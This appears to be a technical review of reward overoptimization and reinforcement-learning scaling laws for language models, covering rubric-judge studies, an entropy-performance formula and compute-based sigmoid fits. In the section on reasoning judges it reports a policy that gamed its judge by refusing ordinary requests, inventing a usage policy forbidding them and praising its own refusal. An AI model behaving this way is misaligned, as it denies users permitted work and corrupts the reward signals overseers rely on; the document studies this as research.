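In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics using GRPO. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, this gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In the science run the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.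 The smaller models' gold scores also fell from their peaks.

As a remedy, they left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. In the large science runs this raised the peak by only about two points, but it reduced the later fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4. The reinforcement-learning formula does not easily explain this pattern. It has only two constants, so the position and height of the peak determine the rest of the curve, and two runs with nearly the same peak should decline by nearly the same amount. The declines could differ if one policy moved away from the starting model more slowly, but we can't check this from the published curves because they are plotted against training steps rather than distance from the starting model.

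In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. The formula would predict a 57% loss if d had grown in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues, but the observed 25% if d had grown only 1.8-fold while the steps grew 2.25-fold. Because the algorithm was different, d could have grown at either rate, so the prediction depends heavily on the missing measurement of d.

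To see which criteria the judge was crediting wrongly, Mahmoud and colleagues also had a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth as the main 7-billion-parameter policy, in line with the original experiment.

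With a stronger training judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed below 30% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint. By these measures there was no overoptimization. But when strong judges compared responses without a rubric, they preferred those from the model before reinforcement learning, so by that measure gold reward declined. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

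In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as proxies. Some proxies gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. With every proxy that scored immediately, gold reward rose and then fell. Larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak, as larger reward models had in 2022. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that peak gold reward also grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons.

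Reasoning judges gave a different curve if they had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Gold reward rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply and never fell, because the policy was exploiting the gold judge as well as the judge it trained against. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays. The same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy scored about 90% in creative writing.

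Gao and colleagues had warned that a gold model has its own errors, which training can exploit, and here the curve didn't show that this had happened. All of these experiments use a model in place of human judges, so a steady rise in gold reward could mean either better responses or exploited errors until someone reads the responses.

Gao and colleagues suggested, with little evidence, that equally accurate reward models might be equally robust to optimization. Liu and colleagues' results are also relevant to this idea. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance-level agreement.

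| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judge with the highest agreement produced a decline, while one of the two with the lowest agreement did not. Earlier studies found similar results. In one group of five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained, only the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons avoided overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a DPO policy's accuracy on comparisons and its win rate. Held-out comparisons test a judge on ordinary responses, but the decline depends on how the judge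 scores the unusual responses that optimization produces.

Other shapes are possible in principle. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four for methods such as best-of-n: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and an immediate decline. The smallest DPO models came close to an immediate decline. A fall then a rise would be the most troublesome in practice, because a developer who stopped at the first sign of harm would miss the later gain.

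### KL divergence as a common scale

Most of the 2023 and 2024 experiments plot gold reward against the KL divergence or its square root, but their curves can't be compared directly. Coste and colleagues show best-of-n results up to 8.4 nats and PPO results up to 150, and part of that gap comes from how they calculated the divergence. For best-of-n they used the formula in n. For PPO they averaged half the square of log(p_trained/p_start), which is less noisy than averaging the logarithm itself and can't be negative. The two averages agree only when the policies are close together. If every sampled response were e¹⁰ times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one, the KL divergence would be 10 nats and this estimate would be 50.

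Response length also distorts the measured distance. KL divergence is summed over the tokens in a response, so a policy that writes longer responses tends to accumulate more of it, even if the divergence per token is no higher. Overoptimized policies often write longer responses, so part of the distance on the horizontal axis can be a side effect of the overoptimization that the curve is supposed to measure.

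Even within PPO, one can draw the curve by recording gold reward and KL divergence throughout a single run, or by training a separate policy to convergence at each penalty strength and plotting only the end points. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on KL divergence, whatever the penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted the end points because a policy partway through training may be worse than the best policy at the same KL divergence, which longer training could still reach.

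KL divergence works well as a scale for comparing policies when only the reward model varies. Eisenstein and colleagues could show that mixed ensembles give more reward for the same KL divergence because they used the same algorithm for every policy they compared, so errors in the scale affected all of them in much the same way.

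## Entropy and performance measured across eleven models

Runs with verifiable rewards have no learned reward model to overoptimize, and their performance usually rises and then levels off instead of falling. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues link this plateau to policy entropy and propose a formula that gives performance as a function of entropy.

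### Eleven base models

Cui and colleagues started from base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Five came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), three from Mistral, two from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. The researchers trained them on mathematics and programming and evaluated them on eight public benchmarks. In each round, a model wrote 8 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers dropped prompts whose responses all passed or all failed. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty, so nothing in the objective directly rewarded the policy for staying uncertain.

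The Qwen models and the largest Mistral model trained on harder mathematics problems, while the others trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because harder data made their training unstable. Differences in results between families therefore reflect both the model and the data.

Cui and colleagues also measured entropy and performance on different prompts, computing entropy on batches of training prompts and accuracy on the benchmarks. This probably matters little within one subject, since *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy fell along very similar paths on four mathematics test sets during a single run.

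### Entropy collapse

In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero, while benchmark accuracy rose quickly and then flattened. Averaged over the eleven models, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and over 93%.

Other groups have repeatedly seen the same decline. *PAEC* (2026) reports it under plain GRPO, and Khatri and colleagues found it across changes in batch size, response length, number of tasks and model size. The decline, known as entropy collapse, is gradual. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* describes a smooth decay from step to step, along a path that depends on the training dataset.

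As entropy falls, a model's responses become more alike. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in a model's answers and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 with entropy during training. The model also became overconfident, assigning higher probability to both correct and incorrect responses, and the difference between those probabilities shrank. Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to a positive covariance between a token's current probability and its advantage.

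### The formula and its ceiling

For performance R and entropy H, Cui and colleagues fitted

R = −a exp(H) + b

with two constants, a and b, for each model and task. The quantity exp(H) has a simple meaning: it is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. At 0.69 nats it is 2, and at zero entropy it is 1. The formula therefore makes performance fall in a straight line as the effective number of choices per token grows.

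Entropy can't go below zero, so the highest performance the formula allows is b − a. Cui and colleagues describe a as the rate at which a model converts entropy into performance, but the slope is −a exp(H), so the rate equals a only at zero entropy and is 65% higher at 0.5 nats. The constant b has no direct meaning, because performance would equal b only if exp(H) were zero.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 1. Accuracy is then 18% at 0.5 nats of entropy, 36% at 0.25 nats and 50% at zero, which is the ceiling. It rises 18 points over the first half of the fall in entropy and 14 over the second. A straight line between the same endpoints would give 16 points for each half.

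If the formula holds, a model with almost no entropy left gains almost nothing from further training, however much compute is available. Cui and colleagues say that this ceiling exists for a given model and training dataset if entropy runs out, and they do not regard it as an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts from the first 36 steps

To test the formula on later data, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and forecast the next 200. They evaluated each model every four steps, so each fit used about nine points.

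| Task | Average error, all forecast steps | Average error, final step |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Programming | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |

These errors are small, but the task was easier than it sounds. The first 36 steps were 15% of the run, and if the Qwen2.5 models followed the average time course, they had already made over three quarters of their gains by then. For a model that gains 30 points in all, predicting no further improvement would have been wrong by at most about 7 points. The formula's errors were smaller than that.

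The formula also doesn't include the training step. Forecasting performance at step 150 requires the entropy at step 150, which is known only after training the model that far. Only the ceiling can be forecast from early data alone, assuming entropy will reach zero. Cui and colleagues had also already fitted the same formula to complete runs of the same models, so the forecasts are more a test of whether early data can determine the constants than of the choice of formula. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had the same weakness.

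### Exponential or straight line

Cui and colleagues do not compare the exponential with other formulas. The simplest alternative is a straight line in H, which also has two constants and is hard to tell apart from the exponential at low entropies. Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Between 0 and 0.5 nats, exp(H) rises from 1 to 1.65, and a straight line can stay within about 3% of that rise throughout. For a model that gains 30 points over this range, the two formulas can therefore agree to within 1 point.

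The average time course can't separate them either. Under a straight line, the share of the gain achieved always equals the share of entropy lost. Under the exponential it runs slightly ahead. Assuming that a run starts at 0.5 nats and ends near zero:

| Entropy lost | Gain, straight line | Gain, exponential | Gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| 94% | 94% | 95% | over 93% |

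The measurements are also poorly placed to reveal a bend. Cui and colleagues fitted more than 200 points, but if these were spread evenly over training, about two thirds of them came after the model had lost 94% of its entropy. The slope of the exponential changes by only about 3% in that range, so those points mostly determine the height of the plateau. The bend has to appear in the first twelfth of training, which would contain fewer than 20 points.

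The forecasts provide somewhat better evidence, because errors grow when a formula is extrapolated. If the exponential is right, a straight line drawn through the start of a run and the point where 73% of the entropy is gone would overshoot the ceiling at zero entropy by 6% of the total gain, or about 2 points in 30. The final forecast error in mathematics was well below that, which favors the exponential, but the error in programming was about as large. A proper test would need the same forecasts from a straight line, or models that start with much more entropy. Over a range of 2 nats, a straight line joining the ends of the exponential curve would be off by as much as 24% of the rise.

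The data show that performance rises at a roughly constant rate as entropy falls, but they provide little evidence about whether exp(H) is the right function.

### Two quantities that change with training time

Even a perfect fit would leave open whether performance depends on entropy, because two unrelated processes can produce nearly the same curve. Suppose entropy starts at 0.5 nats and decays exponentially with training steps, while accuracy, for unrelated reasons, approaches its plateau exponentially and 17% faster. For a 30-point gain, a plot of accuracy against entropy would stay within about 0.4 points of Cui and colleagues' formula.

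Neighboring checkpoints from the same run are nearly the same policy, so 200 of them amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests. They do show that both curves are smooth and that the noise is low.

There is also direct evidence of a shared cause. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tracked correct and incorrect responses separately. Entropy was higher in incorrect responses and fell much faster in them during the early rise in accuracy. The tokens that lost the most entropy, such as "ornament" and "enraged", were unrelated to mathematics. Over the same period, the model became much less likely to leave the final answer unboxed, box several answers, write garbled or repetitive text, or mix languages.

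Fixing formatting errors lowers entropy and raises accuracy at the same time. A response with the right answer in the wrong format fails the check, so a model that learns the format scores higher without reasoning any better, and its output also becomes more predictable. This would explain much of the early part of the curve without assuming that the model gains accuracy by using up entropy.

Deng and colleagues found a different pattern later in training: more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update, and learning was concentrated in a small number of uncertain tokens where the reasoning could take different directions. A single curve covers both stages, although the model learns differently in each.

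### What sets the constants

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with RLOO (which compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt) and with PRIME (which also rewards intermediate steps), and all three gave the same curve of accuracy against entropy. This agreement between runs is more informative than the points within a run, because if entropy and accuracy changed at unrelated rates, different algorithms would tend to produce different curves. Cui and colleagues concluded that the constants a and b reflect the model and the training data, not the algorithm. The constants did change when the training data changed. The formula also fitted Qwen2.5 models that had already been instruction-trained.

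This is the best evidence for the formula, but it comes from one model and from three algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Other changes to the training procedure seem to shift the curve. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses. Entropy was nearly identical at each step, but the run with larger batches performed much better throughout, so at least one of the formula's constants must depend on batch size.

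Jin and colleagues' results allow a numerical check. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one dataset, without entropy or KL control, and varied only the number of updates per batch of responses. Before training, the model averaged 20.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. With one update per batch, it reached 44.1% and ended at 0.118 nats. Putting these two points into the formula gives a = 0.75, from which one can calculate what the other runs should have achieved:

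| Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy from the formula | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 52.2% | 45.0% |

According to the formula, the extra loss of entropy should have raised accuracy by about 8 points, but it raised it by less than 1. The comparison is imperfect because Jin and colleagues report entropy at the last step but accuracy at the best checkpoint, which may have come earlier. The formula would still be wrong in that case, because if the run with two updates per batch peaked while its entropy was still near 0.11 nats, the later fall to 0.023 brought no improvement.

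Model size had a more regular effect. Across the five Qwen2.5 models, both a and b changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, much like the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n. Cui and colleagues suggest using the trend to forecast a large model's performance from runs on smaller ones, but they report no such forecast. Each trend line has two constants fitted to only five models, so a close fit is limited evidence for the trend. If the trend implies a rising ceiling, it must also bend eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

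### Exceptions

Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, and they name two projects with different entropy patterns. DeepScaleR used a different starting model. LUFFY, introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines seven of the model's own responses to each prompt with one solution written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Simply adding the R1 solutions made entropy collapse faster than usual. Yan and colleagues then gave more weight to tokens in the R1 solutions to which their own model assigned low probability. This preserved more entropy, and the trained model scored over 6 points higher on average across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained with earlier methods.

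Unlike Cui and colleagues' experiments, LUFFY uses outside solutions and a small entropy bonus, so its results limit where the formula applies more than they refute it. The same is true of *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), which continually replaces the training problems with new variants. Its accuracy kept improving while entropy stayed roughly stable, whereas under ordinary training on a fixed set, entropy fell and accuracy leveled off. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' ceiling, which applies to a given training dataset.

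*PaperGuide* (2026) reports that the expected correlation between entropy and performance also did not hold for agents that answer questions about scientific papers by calling tools over several turns. One suggested reason is that the text the tools return adds its own uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy depends on the benchmark, even for models trained only on mathematics. It was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, between −0.15 and 0.09 on four mathematics benchmarks, 0.42 on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 0.63 on a test of instruction following. If all their results lay on one decreasing curve, the correlation would be −1.

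Accuracy can even rise with entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Without the usual clipping of the probability ratio, entropy increased, and accuracy on MATH500 often improved. With clipping, entropy fell steadily, and accuracy sometimes declined. Random rewards are far from normal practice, but these runs show that the direction in which entropy changes does not determine whether performance improves.

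*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports runs in which performance later stalled even though a looser upper clipping limit had prevented entropy collapse. These runs are more direct evidence against the claim that performance stops rising because entropy has run out. The models still had entropy, so something else must have stopped their progress.

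## Performance against compute in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours

Cui and colleagues' formula can give the accuracy at a later training step only once the entropy at that step is known. A formula based on compute avoids this problem, because developers set the amount of compute before a run begins. Khatri and colleagues, who did most of their work at Meta, fitted such a formula to runs that used a total of more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They wanted it mainly to choose between training methods. If early results show where performance will level off, a developer can drop a poor method before paying for the whole run.

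### The sigmoidal law

The formula gives the pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning. The other three constants come from the fit. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

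The role of B is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain made so far divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by 2^B, which is 3.2 when B = 1.7. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute.

This example uses A = 0.645 and B = 1.7 from the longest run, and made-up values of R0 = 0.35 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.498 at 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.639 at 50,000 and 0.643 at 100,000. The first 5,000 GPU-hours raise it by about 15 percentage points, and the last 50,000 by less than half a point.

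When C is much larger than C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is small, and the approximation 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x turns the formula into

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R0) × C_mid^B / C^B

This is a power law, in which each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap to the ceiling by the same factor, again 3.2 in the example. At 50,000 GPU-hours the two versions of the example agree to within 0.0002, so a sigmoid and a power law differ meaningfully only at low and medium compute.

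Khatri and colleagues treat A as measuring how good a method can become, and B and C_mid as measuring its efficiency, or how quickly it gets there. But if two runs have the same A and C_mid, the one with the larger B is behind until C_mid and ahead only after it.

### The runs

Most runs trained a dense model, which uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of worked reasoning. For reinforcement learning they used Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they held out 1,000 at random. Runs that used more compute repeated the same training problems. Every 100 steps the model generated 16 responses to each held-out problem, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. A typical run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, of which 64 generated responses and 16 updated the model.

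The pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly during the first pass through the problems, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours. The fits normally exclude this period because less stable methods often stalled or behaved erratically in it. For the longest run, fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.7 whether or not they included the early data.

The researchers first compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and let the stable runs continue. They then combined the best choices into a recipe they named ScaleRL and removed its components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they tested the recipe in larger runs, with bigger batches, longer responses, a bigger model, and programming problems alongside mathematics.

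### The forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours

The longest run used ScaleRL with batches of 2,048 responses instead of the usual 768. A fit to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours (7,400 steps), and the later points stayed close to the extrapolated curve.

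They also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to the same data. Its ceiling was 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every held-out problem on every attempt. When they excluded the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data, such as that from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, when performance had nearly leveled off.

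The shapes of the two curves explain this. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, a power law is steepest at the start and then flattens, while a sigmoid gets steeper until its midpoint, which this run reached only at about 11,000 GPU-hours. A power law can't match that upward bend. Its closest fit is an almost straight line, which requires a small exponent and a high ceiling. Dropping the earliest data removes part of the bend and lowers the fitted ceiling. Power-law fits to pretraining have a similar weakness. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent for one set of data is about 0.048 or 0.074, depending on the final loss assumed.

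### How hard the forecast was

Doubling the compute tests a formula only if the formula predicts a noticeable change in the pass rate. With the invented midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted pass rate rises by only 0.4 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so almost any curve that levels off would have passed the test. The fitted midpoint of 10,909 makes the test harder. If R0 is again 0.35, the predicted pass rate rises from 0.624 to 0.638, or 1.4 points. Random variation in the sampled responses adds at most about 0.4 points of error to each evaluation, so a rise of this size is detectable, especially over several dozen evaluations.

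Other curves that nearly match the first half of the run would have given different forecasts. Both power laws in the table equal the fitted sigmoid at 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The exponential curve approaches a plateau without an S shape, but it stays within half a point of the sigmoid throughout that range.

| Curve | Pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| No improvement after 50,000 | 0.624 |
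| Exponential approach to a plateau | 0.630 |
| Sigmoid | 0.638 |
| Power law with ceiling 0.74 | 0.656 |
| Power law with ceiling 1.0 | 0.672 |

Khatri and colleagues say the measured curve in their plot saturates near 0.65. When they refitted the sigmoid to the whole run, the ceiling rose to 0.655 and the exponent fell to 1.56. If the midpoint stayed near 11,000 GPU-hours, the refitted curve reaches about 0.646 at 100,000, which is 0.7 points above the forecast. The sigmoid forecast was therefore the most accurate of the five, though slightly too low.

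This is good evidence against power laws with a ceiling that is far too high. It is weaker evidence for the sigmoid over other curves that level off, since the exponential would have missed by less than 2 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a scaling law's errors are random or systematic, because systematic errors suggest that the formula is missing something. The sigmoid may have a small systematic error here, since including the second half of the run in the fit raised the ceiling by 1 point, though this is within the 2-point margin that Khatri and colleagues allow for A.

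Khatri and colleagues cite the accuracy of this extrapolation as one of their reasons for preferring the sigmoid, so the long run is also not a fully independent test of the formula.

Another long run used Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The researchers fitted the curve to results from the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and later results, up to 45,000 GPU-hours, again matched it. Scout's ceiling was 0.710, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the compute.

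The share of the total gain that a run has made at a given point depends only on B and C_mid, so it needs no assumption about R0:

| Run | Fitted up to | Gain made by then | Checked up to | Gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, batch of 2,048 | 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 100,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 45,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
| 8B, batch of 768 | 8,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 16,000 GPU-hours | 97% |

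By this measure, the Scout forecast was harder than the better-known forecast at 100,000 GPU-hours, but in all three cases the model had made at least 90% of its gain before the forecast began.

A run with longer responses, of up to about 32,000 tokens each, may have been a much harder test. Its midpoint was 11,272 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues planned between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours for each of the larger runs and fitted the curve to the first half. If this run was planned for 30,000 GPU-hours, the model had made only 63% of its gain when the fit ended, and the forecast covered another 23%. They report that the forecast was correct.

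### Choices that raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times with identical settings to measure how much the fitted ceiling, A, varies by chance. It varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as meaningless. That threshold may be slightly too low. When they varied the number of responses per problem between 8 and 32 at a fixed batch size, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610 in no consistent order, and they judged the curves to be essentially the same.

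Several changes had larger effects:

| Change | Ceiling A | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | 0.52 → 0.61 | not given |
| Batch from 768 to 2,048 responses | 0.610 → 0.645 | 2,542 → 10,909 |
| Response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 → 0.645 | 2,542 → 11,272 |
| Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.610 → 0.710 | 2,542 → 4,242 |

The chips that generate responses and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Update rules such as GRPO divide one of these probabilities by the other, so even small mismatches distort training. The precision change reduces the mismatch by calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both sets of chips.

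In the early comparisons, two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, reached a much higher performance ceiling than the initial one, which came from DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio at different distances above and below 1. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO caps each token's ratio and uses it only as a weight, so a token whose ratio exceeds the cap still contributes to learning, whereas ordinary clipping can remove its contribution.

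DAPO's ceiling, A, first increased and then decreased as the researchers raised the upper clipping limit. CISPO gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. This is a practical advantage of CISPO, because a developer who picks a poor clipping limit for DAPO may mistake the resulting plateau for a limit of the model.

Larger batches and longer responses raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress. If R0 is 0.35 in every run, the fitted curves put the standard recipe about 6 points ahead of both variants at 16,000 GPU-hours. The longer-response run overtakes it only after about 31,000 GPU-hours, and the larger-batch run after about 34,000. A developer who picked the leader at 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore choose the wrong settings for a run of 100,000. Avoiding this mistake is the best reason to fit curves, but doing so depends heavily on the fitted ceilings being right.

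### Choices that mainly changed the speed

PipelineRL, a way of organizing the work between chips, clearly improved efficiency. The fitted exponent improved substantially, while the ceiling was similar or slightly higher. In the more common arrangement, the model writes a large batch of responses and the trainer then makes several updates from it, so the later updates use responses from an outdated version of the model. PipelineRL immediately sends each updated version to the chips that write responses, even if they are halfway through one. The chips spend less time idle, and the responses come from a more recent version of the model.

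Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards for one prompt, dividing them by the standard deviation for the whole batch, and not dividing them at all gave similar curves.

Other choices are harder to classify, and Khatri and colleagues do not always classify them the same way. ScaleRL permanently drops a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. This raised the ceiling in the direct comparison, but in their summary they list such data selection among the choices that mainly affect efficiency. Their classification of how the loss is averaged across responses changes in a similar way. They emphasize PipelineRL's effect on the ceiling in an appendix but list it under efficiency in their conference slides.

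Such disagreements are unsurprising because the early runs were short. A fit from 1,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours uses about 17 evaluation points to estimate three constants. With the final recipe's constants, a run has made only about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, so the remaining 30% is extrapolated. A slightly lower exponent can also offset a slightly higher ceiling in the fit.

### Taking the recipe apart

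In the leave-one-out tests, Khatri and colleagues returned one component of ScaleRL at a time to its original setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants had ceilings (A) within the 0.02 margin, including those with the DAPO loss or without 32-bit precision, although the precision change alone had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the early comparison.

The variants still differed in speed. To compare their exponents, B, the researchers refitted every curve with the ceiling, A, fixed at its average across the runs. B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the variant with the DAPO loss, so each doubling of compute multiplied the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 4.0 for ScaleRL and 3.4 for the variant.

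The effects on the ceiling may have shrunk because the components compensate for one another. For instance, CISPO tolerates unusual probability ratios, so the numerical mismatch that 32-bit precision removes may affect it less. Or the early comparisons may have exaggerated the differences, since they estimated ceilings from short and sometimes unstable runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours the standard recipe has made 97% of its gain, so estimating its ceiling requires little extrapolation. The later tests therefore measure the ceiling more reliably, but they only show what each component contributes when all the others are present.

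Khatri and colleagues favor the first explanation and argue for keeping components that look redundant. Their main evidence is that 32-bit precision helped again when they trained Scout, even with the rest of ScaleRL in place. A component that makes no difference for one model may prevent a failure in another, so a ranking of components by their effect on A may not carry over to another model.

### Stable runs only

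The sigmoid can only rise, so it cannot describe the many runs whose performance declined. The usual warning sign was truncation, when a response reaches the length limit before the model has finished. With batches of 768, once 10–15% of responses were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. The initial method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's GRPO did so after about 6,000.

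ScaleRL avoids this partly by interrupting the model when its reasoning gets too long, inserting a notice that time is up and an instruction to give a final answer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. ScaleRL also had the highest fitted ceiling, 0.61, in a comparison with recipes modeled on four published ones. The researchers single out ScaleRL and the recipe from MiniMax, the company that introduced CISPO, as stable, with longer runs that followed the forecasts.

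The successful forecasts therefore come from recipes that the researchers had selected for behaving predictably, which limits the law to runs that remain stable. The early part of a curve can't guarantee that a run will remain stable, although a rising truncation rate gives some warning. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the sigmoid described most of its runs, but for unstable ones it had to replace the fitted ceiling with the best performance observed.

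### What the ceiling refers to

The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve measures how well the model learns that kind of problem. In runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. In the 100,000-hour run, however, scores on the AIME 2024 competition problems improved consistently with compute, and Khatri and colleagues report that the two kinds of score were generally correlated. They leave a full study of generalization to others.

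The constants also depend on the subject. In a run that trained a single policy on both mathematics and programming, the mathematics curve had a ceiling of 0.595 and an exponent of 2.05, while the programming curve had a ceiling of 0.615 and an exponent of 1.09. The policy was therefore approaching the two ceilings at different rates.

Batch size and response length change A, so the ceiling depends on the combination of model, dataset and recipe, not on the model alone. In their slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. A developer can still change the recipe, but the formula does not predict the new recipe's ceiling.

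*How to scale RL* (2025), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, calls the work the first definitive paper on its subject, but notes that the experiments do not show how different training data would change the curves or which base model to choose for a given budget. The article calls a reproduction on other data essential. It also contrasts these curves with pretraining laws, which help developers choose a model's size and configuration before training. It describes the reinforcement-learning curves as more useful for comparing design choices than as a sign of something fundamental about the models.

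The curve's shape depends partly on the measure of performance. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so its curve against compute must eventually level off. This bound alone doesn't explain the fitted ceilings, which are well below 1. Other measures have no such limit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates agents with Elo scores, which are based on how often one agent outperforms another, and fits a formula in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

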